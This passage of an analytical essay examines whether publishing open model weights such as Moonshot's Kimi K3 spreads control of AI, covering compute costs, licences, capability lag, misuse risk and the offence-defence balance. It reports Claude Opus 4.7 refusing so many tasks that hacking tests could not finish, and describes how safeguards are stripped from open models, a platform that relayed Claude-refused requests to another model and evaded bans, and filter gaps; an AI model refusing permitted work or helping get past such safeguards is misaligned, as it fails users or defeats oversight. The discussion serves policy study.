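Even the smallest copy is too big for a laptop's memory. Unsloth suggests an Nvidia DGX Station, a powerful desktop machine, or a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 GB of memory. For the uncompressed model, a user on the discussion page recommended connecting 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, which together would cost a little over $100,000 and draw up to 2,500 watts, about as much as a large electric heater. A university department or a wealthy enthusiast could afford such a cluster, but no one on the discussion page had measured its speed.

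Ordinary computer memory is cheaper. A user on Hugging Face estimated that a second-hand server with four processors and 3 TB of memory could be built for about $10,000. Its memory would deliver at most a few hundred gigabytes per second. Running K3 requires reading 137 GB for each token, so the server could generate at most a few tokens per second.

*Offloading* lets a computer run a model that does not fit in its memory by keeping part of the model on a disk. If a machine kept the shared 111 GB in memory and fetched only the experts from a drive that reads 14 GB a second, reading from the drive alone would take nearly two seconds per token. Unsloth found a similar slowdown with K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with about one trillion parameters. It ran at 5 to 10 tokens per second with enough memory, but at less than one when it had to use the disk.

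In the slowest example, a commenter on Hugging Face described someone running K3 on a Mac with 96 GB of memory at three tokens per minute. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about five and a half hours. K3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so even a short reply can require many tokens. The Mac's owner has complete privacy and a copy that nobody can switch off, but can use it only for a few short questions that can wait overnight.

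### The licence for large hosts

Moonshot's licence also affects who can sell access to K3 at scale. A hosting business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months from all their business, not just K3. A very large cloud company therefore needs Moonshot's consent to start even a small K3 service.

This tightens Moonshot's earlier terms. Willison points out that the 2025 K2 licence only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. According to Metro Libre, K3.1 Pro has both the separate-agreement rule and a similar display rule. The display rule applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

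Moonshot sought up to 30% of K3-related revenue in early talks with three large hosts, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters reporting in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The companies had not reached an agreement at the time of that report. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, said in July that it already had a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. Analysts cited there expected few users to run K3 on their own hardware because of the cost, which makes agreements with hosts more valuable to Moonshot.

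## Whether public weights spread control when compute stays concentrated

Even if Moonshot dropped its licence terms and let every company sell access to Kimi K3, the companies with the most accelerators would still get far more out of the weights than anyone else. What AI can do for its owner depends on the quality of the model, how many copies run at once, and how long each copy can work on a problem. Publishing the weights gives everyone a model of the same quality, but running more copies or running them for longer takes compute, and a few companies own most of it.

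### What more compute adds to the same weights

Suppose a university and a technology company both run Kimi K3 with the same weights. The university has eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, barely enough to hold the model, and the company has a million, so it can run 125,000 times as many copies. If a job divides into independent parts, such as reading the email of everyone in a country, the company can finish in about four minutes what would take the university a year. The company's actual advantage is somewhat larger because it can batch requests more efficiently.

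Some jobs don't divide like this. If each experiment in a series depends on the result of the one before, extra copies help much less. Many users also don't need extra copies. Eight accelerators may be plenty if the university wants an assistant that no supplier can take away, but far too few to compete with the company or check everything the company's AI produces.

### Who owns the accelerators and who uses them

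The research group Epoch AI counts compute in *H100-equivalents*. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. The unit is rough because real performance also depends on the job.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips needed to come close to the American companies.

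Most leading AI developers are not on the list of large owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what the five best-supplied developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
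| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million, or 30% of the roughly 20 million that Google's share implies for the whole world. The rest is used for purposes such as search, advertising and the work of other cloud customers. Compute is therefore less concentrated among the makers of frontier models than among the owners of data centres. But the makers still have far more compute than a typical downloader. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s to run Kimi K3, and OpenAI had about 54,000 times that much compute. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the other half served around a billion people.

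### When a model's ability comes from longer thinking

More compute can also make each answer better. A "reasoning" model writes out its working before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems when it writes more. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) asked what would happen if AI improved mainly this way instead of through larger training runs.

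When a developer improves a model through training, it pays for the improvement once, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it for free. When the improvement comes from having the model think longer, users pay for it on every task. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, chips that could have handled a million tasks at once can handle only 10,000. The weights are still free, but they are a smaller part of what the user needs. Ord concludes that open-weight models would be somewhat less useful and, for the most part, somewhat less dangerous, though this would not apply to someone who needs good answers to only a few questions. He thinks stealing a closed model's weights would be less worthwhile for similar reasons.

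In an earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord used the rule of thumb that each order of magnitude (factor of ten) of extra inference is worth about 0.7 of an order of magnitude of extra training. A hundredfold increase in inference, or two orders of magnitude, is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 orders of magnitude of training, or about 25 times as much. The company with a million accelerators could give every task a hundred times as much inference as the university does and still work on 1,250 times as many tasks.

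Ord's conclusion depends on three conditions. Training alone must stop producing much better models, so that base models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve only slowly. Developers must put most of their additional compute into *deployment*, the work that models do for users. And longer thinking must keep helping. It helps most with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude more compute, but engineers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

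The result changes if developers use the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times to look further ahead. The researchers then trained the network to predict, without searching, what the search would have found. They repeated this process many times, each time starting from a stronger network. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, comparable to a human professional, and 5,185 with search, far beyond any human. Someone with only the weights and very little compute would have had a strong player, but one with practically no chance against the full system.

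If language models can learn in the same way, much of the benefit of longer thinking will end up in the weights, and publishing them will remain valuable to others. Ord was unsure that they could, and noted in 2025 that no laboratory had visibly managed it. He also warned that a developer could make its private models much stronger without outsiders knowing. Publishing the weights of other models would not spread control of these private ones.

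Events since then don't fit either of Ord's scenarios neatly. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, attributes much of the model's improvement to its size, which suggests that training larger models still improves performance. But he also points out that K3 earned its benchmark scores at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than the leading closed models used on similar tests. Its users therefore have to supply the computing power for part of its ability, as Ord expected.

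Ord's analysis also gives reasons why control might spread. A large training run works best in one enormous data centre, but inference can be spread over many smaller ones. And if serving each customer becomes expensive, the largest company can no longer build one model and sell it to everybody at almost no extra cost, so smaller companies might find it easier to compete. This would help a company with a modest data centre much more than a person with none.

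### How far behind the open models are

People who think open weights spread control can point to how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of many benchmarks. The gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

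The newest measurement of the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the release of each major open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because nobody had released a better open-weight model since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

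It is less clear that the lag is heading towards zero. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. They took eight and a half months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and about five or six months in the current era of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools. But closed developers jump ahead again at the start of each era. Raschka's figures also show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

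The true lag is probably longer than these figures suggest. Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Mowshowitz estimated in July that K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

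Comparing release dates also understates how far open-weight models lag. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and Cloutier and colleagues think the delay may have been about 114 days for Fable 5. With a 114-day delay, an open-weight rival that appears 64 days after the public release is about six months behind the developer. This matters a great deal for concentration of power, because a company trying to get ahead would use its unreleased models.

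The hardware that people can afford adds to the lag. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, so an ordinary person could own a system with recent frontier ability. But the data end in August 2025, and Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks.

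In a more recent report, published in September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete (described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). However, this estimate compares models running in data centres. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single accelerator scored 23 points below. Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, so it had little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

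The objection about compute would stand even if open models did not lag behind closed ones at all. All these studies compare one copy of an open model with one copy of a closed model. They show that the difference in quality is small, which considerably strengthens the case for open weights but does not reduce the 125,000-fold difference in the number of copies.

### Falling prices, rented chips and competing hosts

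The cost of using AI has fallen by up to 50-fold in three years, according to Mozilla. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Edward Kembery (2024) argued that because of such trends, regulators may not always be able to assume that powerful AI needs huge, easily tracked data centres. He cited an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, and thought more people would probably become able to build models somewhat below the frontier.

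The argument is sound for any fixed level of ability, since many people will be able to do in a few years what only a few companies can do today. But efficiency also improves for the companies with the most chips, so it doesn't reduce their lead in the number of copies they can run. If the university's eight accelerators can do ten times as much work next year, so can the company's million. Falling prices help most with tasks for which a certain level of ability is enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, doesn't require the smartest model available.

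People who own no chips can still rent large amounts of compute. At Hyperstack's July price of about $2 an hour for an H100, a million dollars would rent 10,000 of them for 50 hours, if a cloud company had that many to spare. That would be enough to run some 300 copies of Kimi K3. With those copies, a newspaper investigating a huge leak of documents could do in two days what would take a single copy more than a year and a half. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone far without owning chips, but renting on their scale is expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

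Competition among hosts is the best evidence that public weights spread control as well as files, because users of open models are not tied to a single seller. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware.

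Revenue from AI has spread much less than its use. Mozilla estimates that open models do about a third of the work but bring in 4% of the revenue. Low prices help customers, but they leave developers with less revenue to fund the next training run.

### Which powers publication spreads

Premise 2, that publishing weights spreads control across many actors, is true for keeping and modifying a model, and for running it on a modest scale. It is only partly true for serving a model to the public, and mostly false for training the next one. Publishing weights can therefore protect people from losing access to AI, but it does not enable them to match a company with far more compute.

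When weights are public, anyone with enough disk space can hold a copy of the model. The copy is worth having even for people who can't run it today, since hardware will get cheaper. A group of small organisations can also keep the weights until they can share the cost of a server.

The ability to *alter* a model spreads almost as well, because a company pays for the alteration once. A hospital can rent accelerators for a few days, adapt a model to its own records, and use the result for years. Officials at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, reached a similar view in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024). They expected open weights to have little effect on who builds the most advanced models, but to make the market for products built on AI models more competitive.

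Many companies, public bodies and universities can *run* a model for their own needs. This gives them a check on powerful developers when a few copies are enough. For example, a court could get a second opinion on a technical question from a model that neither party controls. But an agency that wanted to examine every decision made by a large company's AI would need far more compute, and the company might be the only one with that much.

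When a model's weights are public, others can serve it without the developer's servers, but they still need servers, and the owners of those servers become new points of control. The three largest cloud companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, host open models alongside closed ones, and Google also develops its own. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union told the NTIA that no law obliges the big cloud companies to host open models and that they might favour their own. NTIA officials warned that public weights could create an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute.

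Governments can also exert control through hosts. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that a free download might count as "information", which American courts might not allow the government to block. As Interconnected points out, Moonshot's licence weakens this protection. A large host now needs a contract with a Chinese company, and the government has clear powers over such contracts. The White House at one point considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios reporting quoted in Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026).

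Chip sellers and the governments that license their exports have similar power over who can become a host. When the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, official exports paused. Epoch AI notes that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. So a country with its own chip industry can escape some of this control, but most countries don't have one.

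*Training the successor* remains the most concentrated power, but Lambert gives two good reasons not to treat the concentration as permanent. First, Moonshot came close to the frontier with far less compute and money than its American rivals. Its researchers were shocked when Lambert suggested that a single OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to use. Second, cheap open models cut into closed developers' profits and leave them less to spend on their next models, so publishing weights can slow the leaders down even if it doesn't help anyone overtake them.

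Lambert thinks that Moonshot's efficiency probably comes largely from catching up being cheaper than making the advances first. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A developer gets no such feedback from people who download its model and run it privately. If this training works well, a company that serves more people will find it easier to build its next model.

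All of this assumes that developers keep publishing weights. According to Interconnected, Moonshot turned to open weights after its first model, which was closed, attracted little interest. Alibaba has at times kept its most advanced model on its own cloud. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly committed his country to open-source AI in July 2026, but he or his successors could change their minds. American developers could not fully replace the Chinese models, because on 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was almost three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If the leading publishers stopped, people would keep the copies they had, which would work as well as before but fall another day behind the frontier each day.

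## How much one attacker can do with public weights and little compute

Planning a single attack may take only a few long conversations with an AI, because the attacker needs good answers to only a limited number of questions. Counterbalancing a powerful owner of AI, however, requires running many copies of a model. To match a company with a million accelerators copy for copy, its opponents would need 125,000 servers that can each hold Kimi K3. The accelerators alone would cost at least $320,000 per server, or at least $40 billion in total.

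Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts the company banned. One belonged to a researcher planning experiments on bird flu, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which gives some idea of how many a serious project takes. At Moonshot's prices, exchanging 5,000 messages with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $250, assuming 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each time.

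Publishing weights could therefore spread the power to do harm more widely than the power to counterbalance other actors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were public, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed. A single model could pose both dangers, because misuse needs much less compute than counterbalancing does.

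The $250 covers only the conversation with the model. An attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out the plan, and the model's help may not lead to a working weapon. Some attacks, such as breaking into thousands of companies at once, require running AI on a large scale. Scarce compute limits those attacks but does little to stop someone who only needs a plan.

### Extra thinking on a handful of tasks

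Ord expected the compute needed for longer thinking to make open-weight models somewhat less dangerous. He made an exception for users who need good answers to only a few questions, and many attackers are in that position.

Suppose a task normally takes 10,000 tokens of output, which cost 10 cents with K3.1 Pro. Having the model think a hundred times as much raises the cost to $10. For a company with a billion tasks, the bill would rise from $100 million to $10 billion, and the company would probably decide against it. An attacker with twenty difficult questions would pay $200.

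By Ord's rule of thumb, that hundredfold increase has about the same effect as 25 times as much training. More models can then reach a dangerous level, even if only on a few tasks, and some of these models seem too weak to be dangerous in ordinary use. A developer who tests a model at its normal settings could miss this, so testers need to use as much compute on each question as a determined attacker would.

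But longer thinking helps most when a computer can check the answers. A hacker can run an attack program, see that it fails, and have the model try again. A person planning laboratory work may get a hundred different procedures from the model and have no way to tell which one works without doing the experiments. So Ord's exception probably matters more for hacking than for biology.

### Who can run and alter the largest models

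Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect hardware to keep most attackers from using the largest open-weight models. They argue that serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of compute and expertise, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models.

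They are right about a person working at home with ordinary equipment. The Mac that ran K3 at three tokens a minute would need more than three years to write the replies in the 5,000-message example. But an attacker can rent better hardware. At Hyperstack's July price, renting 32 H100s for a week would cost about $10,750, and K3 would be answering questions within an hour. The rental company would probably know who paid, but it would not normally read the conversations.

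Small groups already rent hardware for military projects. In one case Anthropic investigated, a group in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and trained models on a rented machine. Anthropic concluded that the group was probably a small team of freelancers and not part of the Russian state.

Expertise is not much of a barrier either, because attackers can use a model that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues themselves point out that a single altered copy can spread to many users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for models with their refusals removed. Many of these uploads may be versions of the same few models or too weak to matter.

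Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models for a 2026 study of biological risk. They found that the models were quite comparable to frontier models in ability, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says many capable actors could both obtain a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals. The low cost fits the House committee's estimate of a few thousand dollars for one Chinese model.

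An attacker may hardly need to alter some models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on *dual-use* biology, meaning work that can serve either medicine or weapons. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on hacking. The result shows that GLM-5.2 may not refuse an attacker who describes the work as ordinary research. It doesn't show that the model would help with an openly stated plan for a weapon, because many of the tasks have legitimate uses.

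An attacker may not need one of the largest models. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as K3. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 60 GB and fits on a single H100.

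La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) describes a report by Crimson Flare on altered models, some of which run offline on a personal computer. Crimson Flare's researchers think these models could make sensitive knowledge about explosives, chemical agents and biological agents easier to get. However, their findings do not show that an inexperienced person could build a working weapon with AI alone, which would still take equipment and practical skill.

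Falling costs help attackers, even though they don't reduce a large company's lead. If a model needs only a certain level of ability to help with an attack, reaching that level will take less hardware every year. Tse and colleagues' barrier is therefore temporary, and a group with $10,000 can probably get past it even now.

If only well-resourced actors could use the largest open-weight models, the missing safeguards would matter less, because such actors could often get around them anyway. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group or a state is more likely to be put off by higher costs or the risk of getting caught. Guerra similarly expects model safeguards to do little against a sophisticated state programme. The missing safeguards matter most if individuals and small groups can use these models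 too, and rental prices suggest that they can.

### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that keeps its weights private can still release them later, and until then it can correct its mistakes. It can add a filter, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or shut the model down. As Zhang explains, it loses all these options over any copy that someone has downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't undo the release, because an attacker can keep the old one.

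Hosts can still monitor and ban their own customers, but a banned customer can rent a machine, where nobody may be watching.

According to Anthropic's report, an automatic monitoring filter blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute.

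The blocked request led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Its developer had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and alerted governments and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days.

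In the bird flu case, the filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help. The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The filter also did little to hinder two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

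The report supports keeping records more strongly than filtering. Filters can't reliably infer a scientist's intent from a technical question. Investigators can examine an account's messages together with its other activity, though they still may not learn the intent. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

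Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if readers conclude that closed models are safer. Still, it reported its own failures, including the operator's quick return. Its monitoring covers only Claude. In another of its cases, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build targeting software while running a separate model on an internal network. If the virologists' platform had relied entirely on a model run that way, Anthropic would not have had a blocked request to prompt an investigation or any accounts to ban.

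Public weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Attackers may be able to find flaws in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Those flaws are harder to find by using the closed model directly, because the company that runs it can monitor and restrict the attempts.

Nobody can undo a release, so the developer has to find dangerous abilities beforehand. This is difficult because tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. The tests also have to cover what the model can do after someone has altered it for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and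 applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Protection that stays in the weights

A safeguard on a downloaded model works only if it is part of the weights and is *tamper-resistant*, meaning it survives deliberate attempts to undo it. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Developers can instead exclude dangerous material from the training data, so the model never acquires that knowledge.

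In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could withstand. This was a large advance, but that much training on so small a model costs at most a few hundred dollars. It is also unclear how well the protection would hold in a model hundreds of times larger.

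A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a text containing the answers, such as a textbook or scientific paper, it answered questions about biological threats effectively. An agent with web access might find such a text by itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, since no tamper-resistant safeguard yet prevents it. Filtering may still limit what a model can do on complicated tasks, because human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Researchers have not tested this directly in large models.

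Dangerous abilities can also come from training on other subjects. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a weaker one gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied conversations contain little about either. General reasoning improves performance on almost every task, including harmful ones, so a developer that filters its data by subject would miss this source of dangerous abilities.

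Moonshot made the largest published attempt at filtering. When it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material on cyberattacks from the texts used midway through training and from the practice tasks used for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

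Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the problems and the released one solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its measured ability. This reduction is unlikely to stop an attacker who can choose among many targets. The released version still outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so the filtering only reduced the improvement from one model to the next.

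Hacking may be especially hard to filter, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, and a model that can't do either is bad at programming. Dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts that a developer can leave out, although the orthopoxvirus and toxin cases show how much it overlaps with medicine. Filtering can also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, but it has now made its model somewhat worse at this.

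Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. This standard is based on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. But the strongest closed models come with filters and monitoring, so a slightly weaker unmonitored model can still give an attacker something new. The standard also loosens over time, since each stronger closed model raises the level of hacking ability that Moonshot would allow itself to publish.

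Guerra doubts that anyone will ever build fully tamper-resistant safeguards, though she points out that people can get around the protections on closed models too. The protection such a safeguard can give is also limited, because an attacker will not pay more to undo it than to train an equally able model without it. The cost of training a model to any given level has been falling about a thousandfold every five years, by the estimate Kembery cited. If the cost of undoing a safeguard fell just as fast, one that costs $1 million to undo today would cost about $16,000 to undo in three years.

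## When equal access to AI favours the attacker

If attackers can eventually undo the safeguards in public weights, safety depends on what defenders can do with the same model. Supporters of open weights expect defenders to keep up (premise 3). Whether defenders can keep up depends on the kind of attack, and giving both sides more AI sometimes reduces safety before improving it.

### What the balance measures

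The *offence-defence balance* compares the cost of causing a given harm with the cost of preventing or limiting it. The idea comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs a $3 million army to beat a $1 million one, the ratio is 3:1.

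Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended this to other kinds of conflict. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of what the attacker invests, *A*, and what the defender invests, *D*. The function gives the ratio of investment needed for a chosen level of success, or the level of success that a chosen ratio produces. Either result can change as both sides invest more, so a 3:1 ratio that achieves a given level of success with small armies may not achieve it with large ones.

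One side rarely has the advantage across a whole field. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

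A threat is *attacker-dominant* if an attacker with the same technology as the defenders and far less money can expect to cause more harm than society would tolerate, however well the defenders spend the largest budget society could realistically raise. This is a much stronger term than "favouring offence". The label depends partly on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and it can stop applying when better defences arrive.

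A threat can be dangerous without being attacker-dominant, since keeping materials away from attackers counts as defence. Nuclear bombs can destroy cities, but only nine states have them, because the plutonium or enriched uranium they need is so hard to make.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat moving first as separate from the offence-defence balance. Burglars, for example, always move first, but a good lock stops most of them.

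Expensive defence does not by itself give attackers the advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research which found that hiding new flaws in proposed software repairs costs about a thousandth as much as defending against this kind of attack. Defenders with ten thousand times the attacker's money may still be able to afford the defence.

A larger advantage for attackers doesn't always mean more harm. In a model of two rival states, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that a moderate advantage does the most harm, because the states pay for large armies and still fight large wars. That result depends on states deterring each other, so it gives little reason to expect the same pattern with terrorists.

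### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest model concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and repaired it. Each side finds flaws at random. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can use *A* × (1 − *D*/100) of them on average. When both sides search equally well, the results are:

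| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides get better at searching for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two mostly find different ones. Later, the defender finds so many that few remain to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

Outspending the attacker does not remove the early phase, in which better AI helps the attacker. If the defender finds ten flaws for every one the attacker finds, the attacker starts with 0.9 usable flaws. AI that makes both sides three times as productive raises this to 2.1, because the attacker now finds three flaws and 70% of them remain usable. The attacker is worse off than at the start only when both sides are more than nine times as productive.

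An invasion can follow the same course. An attacker can mass its troops at a gap in the defences unless the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border.

The pattern is certain to appear when four conditions hold. First, full protection at any one point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can protect every point if it invests enough. Third, some lower level of investment leaves gaps worth exploiting. Fourth, the total harm is negligible only if the harm at every point is negligible.

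Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is on average 0.4 out of ten but 40 out of a thousand. If both sides add weapons at this ratio, more missiles hit the ship. The ship can't block every missile by packing interceptors closely together, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so their paper does not show that defenders against biological attack would eventually win.

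In the software model, publishing weights can help defenders, who do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This is more likely if both use the same AI model. A company could run the public model on its own program and repair the flaws it finds, leaving fewer for an attacker with the same tool.

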